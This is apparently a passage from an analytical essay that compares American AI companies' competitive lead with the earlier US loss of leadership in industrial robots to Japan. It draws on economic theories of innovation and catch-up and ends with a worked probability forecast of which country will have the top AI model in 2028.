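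A lead widens by itself only if the leader's speed advantage grows with it. If each point of lead adds k to the difference between a and b, the change in the lead becomes (rk − c)L. The lead then accelerates if rk is larger than c and shrinks if it is smaller. With the same values for r and c, k would have to exceed about 0.14. A company five points ahead would need its AI to add at least 70 percentage points more to its research speed than its rival's AI added.

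Google was catching up at the time of its and Anthropic's reports, even though the reports might seem to meet that condition, since Anthropic's pace had doubled and Google's had hardly changed. According to Mantell and Stewart, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 in October and brought Google closer to first place than it had been since February. If DeepMind's explanation is right, extra compute made up for a smaller gain from research feedback. The simple model leaves out this effect because it gives both companies the same starting speed.

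Rivals can copy a leader by the same methods that keep Chinese companies close, such as reading its papers and distilling its models. The newer models in Epoch AI's test already had knowledge of the human training method, a small example of how quickly published ideas become available to everyone's AI. A leader could slow the copying by publishing less or by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would then give up some of the revenue that pays for compute. OpenAI's median researcher already uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, so a company needs a large income to sustain such research.

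As of late November 2026, rivals were not taking longer to match each new leading model, as they should be if one company were pulling away in public. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, went unmatched for 126 days, and the next three leading models for 112, 96 and 47. Fable 5 went unmatched for at most 86 days and Fable 5.2 for about eight. This sequence exaggerates the decline, because a single Anthropic release ended the leads of both GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the later model's lead was necessarily shorter. A company could still be pulling away with models it has not released, and the first public sign might be a model that its rivals cannot match for a year.

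## What carries over from robots to AI

AI companies have usually held first place for less than three months at a time. National leads in robots lasted far longer, from about three years to more than forty. The table compares the main cases and the part each cause played. Many of the dates are approximate because the underlying counts differ.

| Lead | How long it lasted | Adoption and labour | Suppliers | Policy | Company choices |
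|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, robots in use | 1961 to about 1975 | Japanese firms bought more robots each, at first because workers were scarce | Little effect | Little effect | Unimation licensed its design to Kawasaki |
| United States, supplying its own market | 1961 to about 1988 | Few American firms bought many robots | Makers imported more of their parts | Research money went to defence | General Motors joined with Fanuc; American makers built costly robots |
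| Sweden and Germany, electric robots | 1973 to about 1976 | Little effect | Strain-wave gears helped, but anyone could buy them | Little effect | Asea and KUKA chose electric motors early |
| Japan, number of robots made | 1980 or earlier to the mid-2020s | Demanding users at home, then orders from China | Japanese firms made good motors and controls | Loans and leases had a small effect | Makers tried robots in their own factories |
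| China, robots installed each year | Not over | Electronics plants could not keep workers | Local parts became cheaper | Large subsidies, effect uncertain | Makers began with simple robots |
| United States, best AI model | Since 2023 or earlier, not over | No good comparison of use | American firms have most of the advanced chips | Export controls slow Chinese firms | Chinese firms learn from American models |
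| AI companies, first place | Median of 78 days | Little effect | All the leaders can buy chips | Little effect | Each company releases new models often |

### The order in which America lost its robot leads

The United States first lost its lead in using robots. Tani's counts put Japan ahead between 1974 and 1976, and Hogge and Cutchin show it far ahead by 1978. Japan was also making more robots by 1980. American makers still supplied most of their own market then, and imports fell from 16 percent of American purchases in 1979 to 11 percent in 1982.

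Imports then overtook American-made robots in the U.S. market within a few years. The Chicago Fed estimated in 1987 that the United States imported about 40 percent of its robots, with four-fifths of those imports coming from Japan. By 1989 the Commerce Department put imports at 62.7 percent or more, so they probably passed half in about 1988. Most of the American firms that remained made sensors, grippers and other accessories for imported arms.

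American firms kept earning income from the original invention after the United States lost its lead in using robots. In 1983 they still received more in royalties than they paid, though it is unclear when that surplus ended. Miller reports that Kawasaki was still licensing American technology in 1985, 17 years after its agreement with Unimation. Software made up 60 percent of the cost of developing a robot, and people in both the United States and Japan thought Americans were better at it. Adept, the Californian maker of direct-drive robots, stayed American until the Japanese company Omron bought it in 2015, according to USITC's *Industrial Robots in the United States*. American firms are still competitive in supplying robot parts and fitting robots into factories.

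Judged by royalties, exports and product quality, the United States would therefore still have looked like a leader in 1983, at least seven years after Japan had moved ahead in using robots. If AI followed the same order, American companies could still have the best models and most of the revenue long after Chinese firms had moved ahead in using AI. But the order could be different. Chinese models are already popular with developers on OpenRouter, which looks more like American companies starting to lose their home market early than like the United States losing its lead in use.

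In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece suggests that a mature economy may lose its other advantages before its capacity to innovate. To make money from an invention, an inventor needs complementary assets such as factories, a sales network and a repair service. If patents or secrecy protect the invention well, the inventor has time to build or buy these assets, but if rivals can copy it easily, most of the profit goes to whoever already owns the assets.

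The British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. It lost its market lead within six years and left the business in the eighth. Teece thinks pioneers are especially vulnerable while several designs are still competing, because the market may settle on a rival's version. Once the market settles on a design, buyers care more about price, and efficient manufacturing matters more.

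Unimation's history fits Teece's theory well. Its patents earned royalties, but the market settled on electric robots, and Japanese firms already made the motors and controls those robots needed. Japan's advantage in the later stages of development, which Mansfield measured, also fits. But Teece built the theory from similar stories of pioneers that lost, so one more gives it only modest support.

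### Whether wide use matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains far more economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than by inventing it first. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions possible. To spread one, a country has to train many ordinary engineers and connect them with companies. The engineers adapt the technology to one industry after another, and national productivity rises, often decades after the invention.

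Ding uses machine tools as an example in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022). In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany were ahead of the United States in science and built sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used machine tools in more industries. The United States had also gone from fewer than 20 universities to more than 100 within a few decades, and many of them trained engineers. Germany trained many mechanical engineers too, but they concentrated on theory and had weaker links to industry.

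Japanese factories used the most robots and Japanese firms came to produce the most, which seems to support Ding's theory. However, the theory is about whole economies, and Ding treats Japan as a country that fell short. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and American productivity pulled ahead in the 1990s. Industrial robots worked mainly in factories, so even a large lead in using them could not raise productivity much in shops, banks or hospitals.

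Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, find Ding's argument valuable but dispute how much it can predict. Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only after it has spread. Ding replies that researchers have made progress on this, for example by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also thinks governments can do little with a theory about effects that take decades.

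Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which kinds of training and institutions will work. They also ask whether AI is different because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. This could be a serious problem for Ding's explanation, because if a company can ask an AI system to redesign its accounts department, a country may not need many engineers for that work.

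David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. By his figures, Japan had a third of the American population, so it would have needed three times the American output per person to match the US economy. China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of the American output per person. Ding says Japan's population was about half America's, which is closer to the truth. He measures power by combining the size of an economy with its efficiency. Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the American one in the early 1990s and China's is now at about 65 percent, so by that measure China has further to go than Japan did at its peak.

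Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it has a broader base of software engineers and closer links between universities and companies. He criticises American policymakers for concentrating on keeping technology from China, and warns against turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers. Companies that want stricter export controls are betting instead that having the best models will matter most.

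Neither bet will be settled soon. In 2022 Ding suggested that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity, or until the 2050s if counted from the advances of the 2010s. AI already has more than a billion users and is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, but wide use does not guarantee higher productivity. Ding's theory is therefore little help in forecasting who will have the best model in 2028.

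### Which causes have an equivalent in AI

Installation costs and the high returns companies required on investments kept many robots out of American factories. Anyone can try an AI assistant for a small monthly fee and cancel later, so high required returns should discourage AI use much less. But a bank that rebuilds its computer systems around AI still has to make a large investment.

Japanese robot makers also gained from having demanding customers nearby who told them what went wrong. Chinese AI companies have a similar advantage because the main American chatbots are not available in China, which leaves a huge home market to local firms. But an American company can learn from users in most other countries over the internet, so it needs local customers less than Fanuc did. A company that gives away an open-weight model may learn very little from users who run it on their own computers.

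**Labour.** Worker shortages helped start the use of robots in Japan and later in China. Most of today's AI does office work, and high American salaries make the potential savings larger in the United States. But high American factory wages did not lead to more robots, so wages alone are a poor basis for predicting which country will use AI more. China's ageing workforce gives its manufacturers a reason to buy better robots, which could matter more once AI can control them reliably.

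**Suppliers.** Access to key components matters in AI as it did in robotics, but in AI it favours the current leader. The firms catching up in robotics already made motors and controls, whereas the country leading in AI has far more of the chips. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) describes AI as a technology that might become general-purpose, and points out that much of its software is free to use. Firms then have to profit from assets that others lack, such as good data or a distinctive product. Processing power has since become another such asset. By this reasoning, the United States should keep an AI lead more easily than it kept its lead in robots.

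The advantage depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so it is less secure than American ownership of the chip designs suggests. A key supplier can also change hands, as Adept's did. Where AI has to control machines, many of the complementary assets are factories and robot parts, which China has plenty of.

**Policy.** American export controls on AI chips are a much larger intervention than Japan's robot loans and leases. They have no counterpart in the robotics cases, because the American government did not try to keep robot technology from Japan. Teece describes how the government of a country that is catching up can keep a foreign inventor out of local factories and markets until the inventor agrees to license its technology. With export controls, the leading country withholds a complementary asset, in this case chips, from the country that is catching up. We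 can't learn from the robotics cases how well such controls work, or how soon China could replace the chips it cannot buy.

**Company choices.** Unimation taught Kawasaki to make its robots, and General Motors formed a partnership with a foreign robot maker. American AI companies have fewer such agreements with Chinese companies, but Chinese companies can still gain some of the same knowledge from the Americans' published research and their models' answers. American software firms that build products on Chinese open-weight models are making the same trade-off that General Electric and IBM made when they bought robots or designs abroad.

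Unimation was slow to make large electric robots. The nearest equivalent in AI was the move to reasoning models, but the leader, OpenAI, made that move first. The United States also has three companies that regularly compete for first place, whereas Unimation was nearly the whole robot industry in the 1960s. One company's mistake is therefore less likely to end the national lead. A mistake they all share is a greater danger. For example, a cheaper way to build models could make their enormous spending on chips unnecessary.

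### How AI's speed and cost change the comparison

Kawasaki finished its first Unimate seven months after signing its licence. Chinese companies have taken seven months on average to match the best American AI model, without a licence or visits from American engineers. In Japan's rise, selling robots took longer than copying them. Kawasaki then needed nine years to sell 500, because factories had to be persuaded and each robot had to fit its production line. A company can put an AI model online and have millions of users within weeks.

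American AI companies could lose customers much faster than American robot makers did. Local service and spare parts protected the robot makers in the early 1980s, but AI models don't need on-site repairs. An AI company that falls behind can also recover faster. OpenAI has regained first place several times, whereas General Electric and Westinghouse never returned to the robot business. The lead in AI may therefore change hands often without either side losing it for good.

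The cost of training the best models makes it hard for new rivals to enter the market. Scores of Japanese companies sold robots in the early 1980s, and many could design a simple arm with their own engineers, but few companies can pay for the chips to train a frontier model. This should help the leading firms stay ahead, unless rivals can avoid most of the expense through distillation or better methods.

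Robots could speed up their own production to some extent. Fanuc lowered its costs by using robots to make motors, but people still designed the next robot. AI can help design better AI, so a lead in AI could grow through this feedback in a way that no robot maker's lead did. The history of robotics is not enough to determine whether this will happen.

### Leads that lasted

People choose robotics as a warning about AI because the United States lost its lead, which makes it a biased example. Someone who wanted to show that leads last could choose computers in the same two countries and decade.

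In *How America outcompeted Japan*, Frey (2025) recalls that many Americans in the 1980s expected Japan to dominate advanced technology. American producers had left the market for memory chips. Japan's trade ministry had earlier let IBM operate in the country only after it agreed to license its technology to Japanese firms for royalties of no more than five percent. Yet by 1995, when computers began to raise measured productivity, the United States was well ahead. Frey credits open competition and American firms' freedom to rearrange their global supply chains as the technology changed.

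Others read parts of this history differently. Frey says the forecasts failed because America did well, not because Japan stumbled, but Kang points out that Japan's economy grew by less than one percent a year between 1990 and 2019. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, is sceptical of the competition policy that American officials used against IBM when it dominated the industry, which it says undermined a national champion. Whichever account is right, the lead survived both that policy and the forced licences.

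American firms demanded high returns from both robots and computers, Japanese firms were good at manufacturing both, and licences brought American knowledge of both to Japan. These factors cannot fully explain why the United States lost its lead in robots but kept its lead in computers. Computers had uses throughout the economy, and software companies could build on them without owning a factory. AI resembles computers more than robots in both respects.

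The Dutch company ASML is another example of a lasting lead. American and then Japanese companies led in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on chips, before ASML overtook Nikon in the early 2000s. It became the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Its machines depend on specialised parts, such as very precise mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, and on years of work with chip makers. A robot maker could buy the same gears as its rivals, but a company trying to copy ASML would have to reproduce much of its supply chain. However, ASML was chosen as an example because its lead lasted, so it is biased in the opposite direction from robotics, where the lead shifted.

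Several industries provide better evidence than one chosen example. *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) compares six industries.

| Industry | First change of leader | Second change | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | United States to Finland, 1998 | To South Korea, 2012 | 14 |
| Memory chips | United States to Japan, 1982 | To South Korea, 1993 | 11 |
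| Steel | United States to Japan, 1980 | To South Korea, 1998 | 18 |
| Regional jets | Netherlands to Canada, 1995 | To Brazil, 2005 | 10 |
| Wine | France and Italy to newer producers, mid-1990s | Back to the older producers, mid-2000s | About 10 |
| Cameras | Germany to Japan, mid-1960s | None by the mid-2010s | More than 45 |

In the usual cycle, a new country enters with low costs, gradually improves and then overtakes the leader when a new technology, a change in demand or a change in government policy opens a "window of opportunity". The old leader often misses the window because its existing product still sells well. Motorola, for example, kept investing in analogue phones while Nokia moved to digital ones. Robots fit the pattern, since electric drive was the new technology and Japanese factories were the new demand.

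Downturns can also help a challenger. South Korean memory-chip makers kept investing during slumps, when Japanese firms became cautious, and were ready with the next generation of chips. In robotics, Fanuc was profitable enough to wait out the 1987 slump, while American makers left the business. If AI investment fell sharply, the companies best able to keep spending might not be the current leaders.

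Some leaders use a new technology to stay ahead. Japanese camera makers kept their lead when digital cameras replaced film, because much of their existing knowledge was still useful. Lee and Malerba think leads are more likely to last when each advance builds on the previous one and new firms find it hard to enter, as in memory chips. Frontier AI has high entry costs, but copying makes it easier for a rival to build on someone else's advances.

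The new leaders in the table lost their place five times in about 180 combined years of leadership, or a little under 3 percent a year. This counts each leader from the year it took over until it lost its place, or until 2016. The rate for all industries is probably lower, because these six were chosen to study changes of leadership, but it may be higher for a young technology. Binz (2020) found that the speed of early leadership changes differed greatly even among four young industries, so there is no single rate to apply to AI.

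Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, reach a similar result with a computer simulation. The old leaders in the simulation kept or lost their lead depending on how disruptive a new technology was, how strongly they clung to existing methods and how capable they were at the start. The same general process can therefore have several outcomes, and a lost lead is one of them.

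### A forecast worked in steps

The calculation below shows how much the history of robots should change the forecast that an American company will have the highest-scoring public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2028. The estimates from the second step on are invented.

1. **Start with other industries.** At about 3 percent a year, the chance of losing a national lead over two years is about 6 percent. The forecast begins at 94 percent.
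2. **Adjust for what is known about AI.** Chinese models are only months behind, so one very good release could put a Chinese company first. American companies have more chips, export controls have tightened, and scaling01's trend lines for this index do not cross. Suppose a forecaster weighs these facts and raises the chance of a Chinese model in first place to 15 percent.
3. **Describe two possibilities.** Perhaps inventors' leads are fragile, and half of inventing countries lose the lead in production within 20 years. Or perhaps leads are durable, and only a quarter do. Suppose the chance of a Chinese model in first place is 20 percent if leads are fragile and 10 percent if they are durable. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely gets the 15 percent from the second step.
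4. **Add the robots.** The United States put a robot to work in 1961 and had lost the lead in production by 1980. A loss that quick is twice as likely if leads are fragile, so the probability that they are fragile rises from one half to two thirds. The chance of a Chinese model in first place becomes 16.7 percent.
5. **Correct for how the example was chosen.** Suppose there is an even chance that people discuss robots only because the lead was lost. An example chosen that way would show a loss whether leads were fragile or durable. The probability of seeing a loss is then 75 percent if leads are fragile and 62.5 percent if they are durable. These are so close that the probability of fragile leads rises only to about 55 percent, and the chance of a Chinese model in first place to 15.5 percent.

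The history of robots therefore lowers the chance that the United States keeps its AI lead from 85 percent to about 84.5, or to about 83 without the correction. Even a forecaster who became certain from this history that leads are fragile would lower it only to 80. Different starting numbers would change the result, but one example would have a large effect only if it was very unlikely under one of the two possibilities, and a lost lead is unsurprising whether leads are fragile or durable.

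The robotics record matters somewhat more for a later date. Suppose a Chinese model has a 70 percent chance of being in first place at the end of 2040 if leads are fragile and a 40 percent chance if they are durable. The estimate before considering robotics is 55 percent. The robotics record raises it to 60 percent, or to about 56 percent after the correction for how the example was chosen.

Evidence about a particular cause could change either forecast much more than another example of a country losing its lead in robots, steel or phones. If a Chinese company reached first place in AI with far fewer chips than its American rivals, the forecaster would have to reconsider the second step, where the American advantage in chips kept the estimate low.
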